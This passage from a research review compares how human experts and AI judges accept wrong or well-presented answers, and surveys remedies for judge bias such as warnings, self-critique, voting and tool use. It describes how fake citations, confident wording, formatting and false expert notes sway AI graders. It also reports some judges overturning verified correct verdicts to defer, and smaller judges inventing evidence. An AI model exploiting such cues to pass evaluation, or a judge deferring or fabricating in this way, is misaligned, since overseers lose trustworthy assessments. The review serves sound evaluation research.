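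Shekar and colleagues found some evidence that physicians are biased against answers labelled as AI. When the answers were labelled, three of the original four physicians rated the AI answers lower than the doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians, who saw no labels, gave the two kinds of answer similar ratings. This evidence is limited because different people rated the labelled and unlabelled answers, and each answer had only three raters in either case. The comparison also averages over all 150 AI answers, so it doesn't show whether physicians would have accepted the low-accuracy ones without the label.

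The style features the researchers measured don't explain the public's ratings. Low-accuracy AI answers, high-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or reading difficulty. Readers still found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, so some other aspect of the writing may have influenced their ratings.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each human grader in the Open Proof Corpus is wrong about 5% of the time, which is the closest available figure to an expert error rate in mathematics. It includes sound proofs that the graders rejected. If 64% of the proofs they graded were wrong, as in the set used to test AI judges, the graders would have accepted at most about 8% of the wrong proofs (5 / 64). The rate for well-presented errors could be higher, because the estimate doesn't count errors that both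 graders of a proof missed.

### Acting on wrong advice

Wrong advice can cause experts to make far more mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product but in fact prepared by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

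When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced radiologists 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience helped a good deal in those cases, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong.

These drops overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the drops show the difference between right and wrong advice rather than between wrong advice and none. If the right suggestions made the radiologists more accurate than they would have been alone, part of the 60-point fall in the inexperienced group comes from losing that help.

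Any radiologist who followed a wrong suggestion gave a wrong rating, so inexperienced radiologists followed them at most 80.2% of the time, and very experienced ones at most 54.5%. The true rates may be lower, because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and then choose another wrong category.

The setting was also artificial. Nearly a third of the 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than in real use, and no patient depended on the result. More importantly for the comparison with AI judges, each suggestion was only a category, with no confident wording, technical argument or fluent explanation. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a suggestion can influence an expert, but not whether good presentation adds to that influence.

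The supposed source of the advice may not matter much either. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. Among cancers the system missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without the system to 39% with it. This result has no equivalent in judging, because the readers had no wrong answer to accept. They apparently searched less effectively when nothing had been marked. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had ten readers and used a deliberately difficult set of cases.

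Written advice from a language model can mislead physicians too. Sánchez's review describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. Half of the physicians received unmodified suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with serious, deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately. Training evidently did not make them immune, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. The review doesn't report the size of the effect or how many physicians adopted the wrong suggestions.

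Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases, some with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that physicians struggle to tell when to accept a model's diagnosis because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial didn't test this, but Tu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why chains of reasoning misled AI judges.

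Specialists do not always follow bad advice. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists classified skin images with AI assistance. The dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice, and mostly relied on their own judgment. They behaved very differently from the nurses and physicians who accepted half of the wrong recommendations, perhaps because the dermatologists were working within their own specialty and could inspect the images themselves.

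Specialty alone can't explain the difference, because the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were also working in their own specialty. Choudhury and colleagues mention another study by Gaube and colleagues in which substantial groups of both radiologists and less specialised physicians repeatedly followed incorrect advice. The first ten correct suggestions may have made the mammogram readers unusually trusting, but none of these studies tested that.

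### What lawyers prefer

Preference studies resemble pairwise judging more closely. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited sixteen American professors of contract law. The professors wrote questions like those students ask in office hours, and each answered ten that a colleague had written. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions, as did Google's NotebookLM, which had access to the course textbook. From each pair of answers, the professors then chose the one they would rather give to a student, without knowing who had written either.

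Sixteen professors made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between two AI answers. When they compared an AI answer with a professor's, they preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, and the lowest individual rate was 56%.

This preference doesn't show that the professors were fooled. The simplest explanation is that the AI answers were usually better, especially since the professors had aimed to spend no more than three minutes on each of their own answers and to do no research. The professors also flagged only 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. The rate for individual colleagues ranged from 1.0% to 39.8%.

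But polished errors could still have gone unflagged. The professors who chose the answers also did the flagging, so if they missed an error, the answer containing it could win the comparison without being flagged. The question writers said that 24 of the 40 questions had a clear answer, and an independent check of the answers to those questions would have shown whether the preferred ones were correct. The study measured preference instead because many legal questions have more than one defensible answer.

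Salinas and colleagues also tested which features of the text predicted the professors' choices. Longer answers won more often. Neither a confident tone nor "legal anchors" (presumably references to legal sources) made a clear difference. Answers that scored as easier to read won less often, perhaps because precise legal writing tends to use longer words and sentences. These are correlations, so longer answers may have won because they explained more. The AI answers also won more often than their length and style predicted, which suggests the professors valued the content, although unmeasured features of style could have contributed.

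Lawyers and law students showed a similar preference for length in an experiment reported in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024). The participants, 33 lawyers and 42 law students, read two documents written by the researchers in which a debtor acknowledges a debt. One was about 200 words long and the other about 250. Participants scored each document's correctness from 1 to 5, and 34 gave the longer one a higher score, nine gave the shorter one a higher score, and 32 scored them equally.

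Both documents met the requirements of Czech law, so neither was a wrong answer and the study has no false acceptance rate. The longer document explained the origin of the debt in more detail and more clearly, which a lawyer could reasonably count towards correctness.

Labels on the documents led to a clearer mistake. One group saw the longer document marked "human-crafted" and the shorter one marked "AI-generated", and the other group saw the labels reversed. Averaged over both documents, the correctness score was 4.69 with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. The label can't have changed whether a document was legally correct, so at least some of these scores must be wrong.

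The label was enough to cancel the preference for the longer document. When that document had the human label, 26 of 39 participants scored it higher and nobody scored the shorter one higher. With the labels reversed, seven participants favored the longer document, nine favored the shorter one, and 20 gave them equal scores. The lawyers seemed less affected by the label than the students were, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

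The AI label made readers mark down valid documents, which is the opposite of accepting polished errors. Participants also saw both labels side by side, which may have revealed the experiment's purpose and encouraged them to look for faults in the document labelled as AI.

### Confident tone and source labels

None of the experts above graded the same wrong answer in confident and hesitant wording. Members of the public did something similar in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Each of 800 online workers saw a picture and a description of a moral situation, an AI verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest contained a planted error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail). The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged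 versions and "definitely" and "without doubt" in the confident ones.

Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning had a hedged tone, 47.0% when the tone was neutral and 40.5% when the tone was confident. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny.

These percentages for tone seem to include cases with sound reasoning, though, because all three are well below the average of about 58% for flawed reasoning. People reported errors in 39.4% of cases with a missing step, 69.0% with a contradiction and 66.3% with an invented detail, but also in 15.5% of the sound cases. Some of the decline under confident wording may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. Confidence may have made readers more lenient towards all reasoning, sound or flawed, as explanations did to the AI judges in the image study. But tone had its largest effect on cases with missing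 steps, so confidence probably did hide some real errors.

Tone did not noticeably change how much participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Agreement and trust were more closely related to whether participants spotted an error. Those who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict almost as much (4.08 out of 7) as those who read sound reasoning (4.21). The experiment can't show whether agreeing with the verdict made people read the reasoning less critically, or missing the error gave them less reason to disagree.

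The people in this study reacted more to confidence than to doubt. Moving from neutral to confident wording changed the reporting rate by 6.5 points, while moving from neutral to hedged wording changed it by 3.4. By contrast, confident wording seldom made the AI judges in EMBER accept more wrong answers, and their main failing was rejecting right answers that were hedged. This contrast is tentative because moral reasoning has no answer key, while EMBER's pointwise judges were given one. Neither kind of wording had much effect on EMBER's human annotators, who had the same key.

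Source labels had a larger effect than tone in *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 505 people rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Different groups read the same comments with different labels. On a scale from 1 to 5, the fallacious comments averaged 2.40 without a label, 2.53 when labelled as written by AI, and 3.35 when labelled as written by a human.

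The human label did not indicate quality, so readers who rated a fallacious comment almost a point higher because of it made the same kind of mistake as an AI judge that defers to a claimed author. Because the label hardly changed ratings of the sound comments, it made readers worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. A label saying that a human had written the comment with AI help had almost the same effect (3.37), but one saying that AI had written it with human help did not (2.59).

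Readers who saw either of the two labels that raised ratings finished the survey about three minutes sooner on average than readers in the other groups. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign of less careful reading. The participants were not experts in logic. The study also had no pass mark, so the ratings can't be converted into a false acceptance rate.

### People and AI judges on the same items

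The table shows which of these studies can provide rates of the kind used for AI judges. The radiologists' rates describe how they responded to suggestions, and the rates for wrong suggestions are upper limits.

| Study | Participants | Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 physicians | Grading | 50.0% | 16.5% |
| Shekar and colleagues | 96 members of the public | Grading | About 87% | About 5% |
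| Park and colleagues | 800 online workers | Grading | 31.0% (contradictions), 33.7% (inventions), 60.6% (missing steps) | 15.5% |
| Nahar and colleagues | 505 online participants | Grading | No pass mark | No pass mark |
| Harasta and colleagues | 33 lawyers, 42 law students | Grading | No wrong answers | No pass mark |
| Salinas and colleagues | 16 law professors | Preferring | No answer key | No answer key |
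| Dratsch and colleagues, in Sánchez | Inexperienced radiologists | Acting on advice | At most 80.2% | 20.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in Sánchez | Very experienced radiologists | Acting on advice | At most 54.5% | 17.7% |

The only false acceptance rate for professionals grading answers comes from the nurses and physicians. It falls within the wide range found for AI judges, but the professionals and the AI judges graded different material, so the figures can't show which group is more easily misled. A fair comparison would give both groups the same items, and three of these studies did also give their items to AI models.

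Park and colleagues asked six models to find the errors that they had planted in the moral reasoning. The models detected between 30% and 68% of the missing steps, compared with 39.4% for people. They detected 70% to 94% of the contradictions, compared with 69.0% for people, and 50% to 88% of the invented details, compared with 66.3%. People were about as good as the weaker models at finding contradictions, and in the middle of the range for the other errors. Both models and people had the most trouble noticing that something was missing, as AI judges did with shortened mathematical solutions and incomplete medical answers.

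Even this comparison is uncertain, because how many errors are detected can depend on how the instructions are worded. In one test, a model detected 31% of the missing steps when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the possible types of error, with the same rate of false alarms. People might also have done better with a list of what to look for. The published model results are grouped by type of error but not by tone, so they don't show whether confident wording misled the models as it seems to have misled people.

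Nahar and colleagues had people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rate the same comments under the same labels. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels. On this task, the models were less susceptible to the labels than people were.

Although the models resisted the label, they were no better than people at judging arguments without one. Without a label, people rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones, compared with 1.2 points for Gemini and only 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and Claude. Among people who saw the misleading human label, the difference was about 0.5 points, smaller than for any of the three models.

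The models' stability may not extend to other labels. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o's choices shifted when a label attributed one answer to an expert, which is a stronger claim than saying a human wrote it. Nahar and colleagues also cite earlier research in which both human and AI evaluators were susceptible to authority cues.

Only the law study compared an AI judge with experts. Salinas and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick choose between the same pairs of answers that the professors had compared, and found that it agreed with the professors' majority about as often as the most typical professor did. They then used it to rank nine more AI systems.

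High agreement was fairly easy to achieve because the professors usually chose the AI answer. A judge that always chose it would have matched an individual professor's choice in about 75% of the comparisons between a professor's answer and an AI system's. Agreement among the professors has the same problem. Two professors who independently chose Gemini's answer 76% of the time would agree on about 63% of pairs, whatever their reasons. The professors actually agreed on between 65% and 77% of pairs, depending on the type of question.

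Shared mistakes would also have raised the agreement, for example if the professors and the judge both gave some long answers too much credit.

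## Changes to the judge that reduce deference

Human experts accept wrong answers too, and their time is expensive, so researchers have tried to improve the AI judge itself.

A judge can accept fewer wrong answers simply by becoming stricter, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it was given Qwen3-8B's reasoning. A useful change lowers the false acceptance rate without raising the false rejection rate much. Most of the studies below report only pairwise accuracy or another combined score, so it is often unknown how many more right answers the judge rejected.

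### Stronger judges

A stronger model should rely less on surface cues because it can check more of the content. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 with four successive releases of MiniMax's model. It used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse response has some superficial appeal, and scored how much a fixed string of harmless padding affected each judge. The score fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, to roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax judges.

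Part of that fall probably reflects how poor the smallest judge was. Qwen3-1.7B chose the better response in only 46.3% of pairs, which is below chance, and a judge that is close to guessing may change its verdict for almost any reason. The gains from larger models also shrank quickly. Accuracy rose to 61.7% with the 4B model but only to 67.8% with the 32B model, and on another dataset, PandaLM, the 32B model did no better than the smallest one.

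Stronger models have lost some biases but kept others. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran CALM's tests on two LLM judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's beyond what chance would explain, but at most 6% of any newer judge's. The newer judges reacted no less strongly than the older ones to emotional wording and invented citations.

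Layout also has a large effect on verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bullet points. An unbiased judge would declare a tie. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and only 0.10 for GPT-4o, which is older than both. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, while every AI judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

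### Reasoning first and asking in both orders

A judge that writes an analysis before its verdict has to look for reasons in the content. In Soumik's tests, writing the analysis first reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik also tested it on 200 LLMBar pairs, along with the common precaution of judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts differ. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

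| Judge | Standard prompt | Reasoning first | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 83.0 | 78.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 76.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5 | 70.5 | 60.0 |

Reasoning did not lower any judge's accuracy, though only Claude's gain is clearly more than chance. Reasoning may still hurt pointwise judging. In the EMBER tests, it made Llama-3-70B reject many more correct answers that were hedged.

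Judging each pair in both orders made every judge less accurate, partly because Soumik counted ties as errors, since every LLMBar pair has a better response. The ties are useful if a person reviews them, because they mark the verdicts that depended on the order. But swapping can't remove the effect of a cue inside an answer, such as neat headings on a wrong answer, because the cue is there in either position.

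### Several judges voting

If each judge is right more often than not and the judges make mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as judges join. Judges that make the same mistakes add much less. Suppose that n judges' errors all have the same variance, and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times that of a single judge. Independent judges would achieve the same variance with only this many votes:

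effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so adding judges can't raise it beyond that limit.

| Correlation ρ | Five judges | Ten judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.20 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.68 | 1.34 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The last two rows are close to what Yang and colleagues measured when they formed juries by sampling one model several times. On LLMBar, the correlations were 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 juries and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax juries. Five Qwen3 votes therefore contained barely more information than one.

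Yang and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is an odd example, because voting should make a judge that is wrong more often than right less accurate, and five independent votes would have lowered this one's accuracy to about 43%. Their comparison across all the single-model juries is better evidence. Predictions that assumed independence differed from the observed LLMBar accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that used the measured correlation.

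Mixing different models helps, but less than it would if the judges made independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, which by the formula implies an average correlation of about 0.21. Shared errors remained when the judges differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), panels levelled off at 2.3 to 3.1 effective votes, with almost no gain beyond five judges, and no weighting of the votes could recover more.

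Voting still removes some random error. In the Open Proof Corpus, majority verdicts were slightly more accurate than single ones for most judges. Voting helps less with deference, because if every judge on a panel prefers the confident-sounding answer, the majority verdict will favor it too. A mixed panel might do better against persuasive rhetoric, since Cai and colleagues found that the techniques that misled one judge were poor predictors of what would mislead another. None of these studies tested whether a mixed panel does better.

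When Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B debate the much stronger GLM-5.1, the debate gave no advantage over using GLM-5.1 alone. The final verdicts were 89.7% accurate, compared with 90.0% for GLM-5.1 by itself. Accuracy rose by 24.3 points between the first round and the final verdict, but some of that gain may be an artefact. The program recorded a first-round verdict of "A" whenever it couldn't read the reply, and nobody logged how often this happened.

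### Warnings and self-critique

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* tests two cheaper changes. One is a warning in the prompt that names the bias to avoid. The other is self-critique, in which the judge gives a verdict, examines whether the bias influenced it, and then decides again. For each cue, the benchmark has 500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, with the cue always on the wrong one. The authority cue adds made-up citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer. The confidence cue is meant to make the wrong answer assertive and the right one uncertain. The formatting cue lays out the wrong answer professionally and leaves the right one as plain text. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the right answer.

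| Judge | Cue on the wrong answer | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Authority | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Confidence | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Authority | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Confidence | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Formatting | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
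| Gemma 4 26B | Authority | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Confidence | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Formatting | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |

Only the authority cue caused many errors, and the warning worked best there. Claude initially chose the wrong answer in 106 of the 500 authority pairs. Self-critique corrected 28 of those errors and the warning corrected 62. When self-critique failed, Claude typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. In those cases, a clearer rule that a false answer must lose might help more than self-critique.

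Self-critique turned none of Claude's right verdicts on these pairs into wrong ones, and the published figures imply that the warning did so in only three of 394 cases. But in the authority items only the wrong answers carry a citation, so a judge could get every item right by always choosing the answer without one, and the benchmark would score that as perfect resistance to the bias. In a law exam, the same judge would mark down candidates who cited their sources properly. A fair test would also put the cue on right answers and compare the results with pairs that contain no cue. Without the pairs that contain no cue, we can't tell whether some of the 106 errors came from the judge not knowing the answer.

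The critique was less effective on authority items when the prompt did not name the bias. Claude scored 80.8% when asked to look for any systematic bias and 84.4% when given definitions of all seven types in the benchmark. Whether the prompt attributed the earlier verdict to Claude or to another model made almost no difference, so a preference for its own verdicts doesn't explain the missed corrections.

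### Typed decision models

A typed decision model takes a question with a fixed list of allowed answers and returns a probability for each one, without writing any text. Most are ordinary language models that developers have fine-tuned to do this. As a judge, such a model might give a probability of 0.8 that answer A is better. It writes no reasoning that could sway its verdict. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the typical LLM judge from 2026 cost 37 times as much as such a model.

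They ran twelve tests, based on CALM, on eight of these models and counted a bias when a cue clearly changed more than 5% of verdicts beyond chance. Every model was biased in at least three tests, and one was biased in eight. By this standard, all eight were sensitive to the order of the answers, while none of the five LLM judges from 2026 were. A claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6% of verdicts beyond chance for the LLM Qwen3.8-27B, but 26% and 27% for two decision models built on it. Changing the format therefore brought back biases that newer LLM judges had largely lost.

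Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone had the largest effect, lowering the typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Both answers in those pairs are correct and differ mainly in clarity, so this drop doesn't show deference to a wrong answer. The emotional rewrite may also have made the better answer less clear, in which case part of the drop was justified.

A judge that distrusts citations can appear to have good judgment if a test adds them only to the worse answer. The typical decision model chose the better answer 66% of the time without citations, 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation and 41% when the better answer did. The citations made the models less likely to choose an answer, whether it was better or worse. This distrust may have been reasonable, since the citations were fake and some were implausible, but nobody has repeated the test with real ones.

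A developer could use the probabilities to decide which verdicts to send to a person or a better judge. In most of the tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Checking only the uncertain verdicts would still miss some reversals, because emotional wording and citations on the better answer reversed confident verdicts too.

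LLM judges can also give a confidence score with each verdict, but the scores are often too high. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is right and the other subtly wrong. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for the most accurate judge, Qwen3-235B, and 39 for GPT-4o, which was right about half the time. Setting aside GPT-4o's low-confidence verdicts would still leave many mistakes made with high confidence.

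### Tools for checking the facts

A judge that can run code or query a database doesn't have to rely on how an answer reads. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether this protects it from deference. Four judges assessed whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving files or repairing software, and could inspect the result. The researchers then added a note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's, and had the judges assess each case again. The note was therefore false whenever the judge had been right without it.

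The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, the agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and answered "yes" with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it again confirmed them all but wrote that it deferred to the expert, and answered "no" with a confidence of 0.70.

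In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. The two smaller judges more often stopped investigating early or made up evidence. The Claude judges also changed more verdicts on cases where they investigated longer. This doesn't show that investigation does harm, because hard cases may take longer and leave more room for doubt.

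On four of the five datasets, the false expert notes were more likely to make judges fail good work than pass bad work. The opposite was true on the fifth, a software-repair dataset.

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies for deference on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A reversal is harmful when the note leads the judge to change a right verdict to a wrong one, and helpful when it leads the judge to correct a wrong verdict.

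| Remedy | Harmful reversals | Helpful reversals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each point | 16% | 19% |
| Second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The simplest remedy, adding one sentence, prevented the most harm but also lost more than half of the corrections. It prevented 13 harmful reversals for every 100 verdicts that were right without a note, and lost 18 corrections for every 100 that were wrong. If every note contradicts the judge, as in this experiment, the added sentence improves overall accuracy when the judge is right without a note more than about 58% of the time. Only about a third of the helpful reversals came from better investigation, so in many of the lost corrections the judge had simply deferred to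 a note that happened to be right.

Brown and colleagues also wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would face, an advantage it would not have in ordinary use. Removing earlier reviews from the prompt would prevent this kind of deference altogether, but the judge would lose the correct reviews too.

### Solving the problem before reading the answer

A judge that works out its own answer first can compare the candidate's answer with it, however well the candidate writes. This helped GPT-4 on the MT-Bench mathematics questions and, to a lesser extent, the judges in the image study by Cai and colleagues. For proofs, a reference solution and marking scheme serve a similar purpose.

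Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested the method on 11 judges. With ordinary step-by-step judging on MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic fields, the share of answers the judges marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Answering a question correctly was only weakly correlated with grading it correctly (0.13 to 0.29, after accounting for whether the candidate was right).

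Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as the reference. The correlation rose to between 0.41 and 0.59, which means the judges were making better use of their knowledge. This method graded MMLU Pro answers better than ordinary judging when the judge could correctly answer more than about half of the questions itself. Below that level, the harm from errors in the judge's own answers outweighed the benefit of having a reference.

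A judge that accepts a candidate's answer only if it matches its own will reject right answers whenever the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge answers ten-option questions with 80% accuracy and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong options. It rejects 20% of right answers and accepts about 2% of wrong ones (0.20 / 9), because it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. If its accuracy is 50%, it rejects half of all right answers and accepts about 6% of wrong ones. Real judges will accept more wrong answers than this, since language models tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

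Lin and colleagues report a combined score, so their results don't show how many right answers the judges rejected. They also did not vary tone or layout, so it is unclear whether the method reduces deference or only ordinary leniency. The method suits questions with one short answer, such as which drug to give first in anaphylaxis, but is harder to apply to a care plan or a legal opinion, where two good answers may have little in common.

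### Rewriting answers in a neutral style

If a judge responds to style, a developer could have another model rewrite every answer in the same plain style before the judge sees it. Soumik recommends standardising the layout for this reason but didn't test it.

In the closest test in mathematics, standardizing the style of solutions improved a judge's grading only slightly. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that the judge had misgraded by at least two points and had them rewritten in a standard format with the same logic. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by at least two points and gave the correct mark to only 2.8%. Even this improvement may be partly luck, because cases chosen for being badly misgraded tend to be graded better on a second attempt. Style was evidently not the main cause of these errors. But students' work is often untidy, so the result is weak evidence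 about polished wrong answers from language models.

Rewriting was more effective against a different bias, judges' preference for their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. An "attractive" style reduced measured self-preference from 3.3% to 1.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. A "humorous" style had a weaker effect on two Qwen models. Neither style is neutral. The bias never disappeared, which suggests that the judges also favoured something in the content.

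The rewriting can wrongly change the content of an answer. A model that rewrites "take 15 mg of methotrexate every day" might correct the dose to once a week, and the judge would then pass an answer whose original dose could kill the patient. The model might also add claims, as the one in the study by Chen and colleagues often did when it was only supposed to pad sentences. A developer would need to check that the rewrite leaves doses, citations and conclusions unchanged.

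Rewriting an answer in a neutral style also removes some evidence of whether it is correct. Hedges are a weak sign of error, and an accurate answer sometimes needs them. Reasoning that wanders or contradicts itself can reveal that the writer was guessing, and smoothing it over would make a bad answer more convincing. Removing only headings, bold type and bullet points is safer, though a patient may still need a dosing schedule set out as a list.
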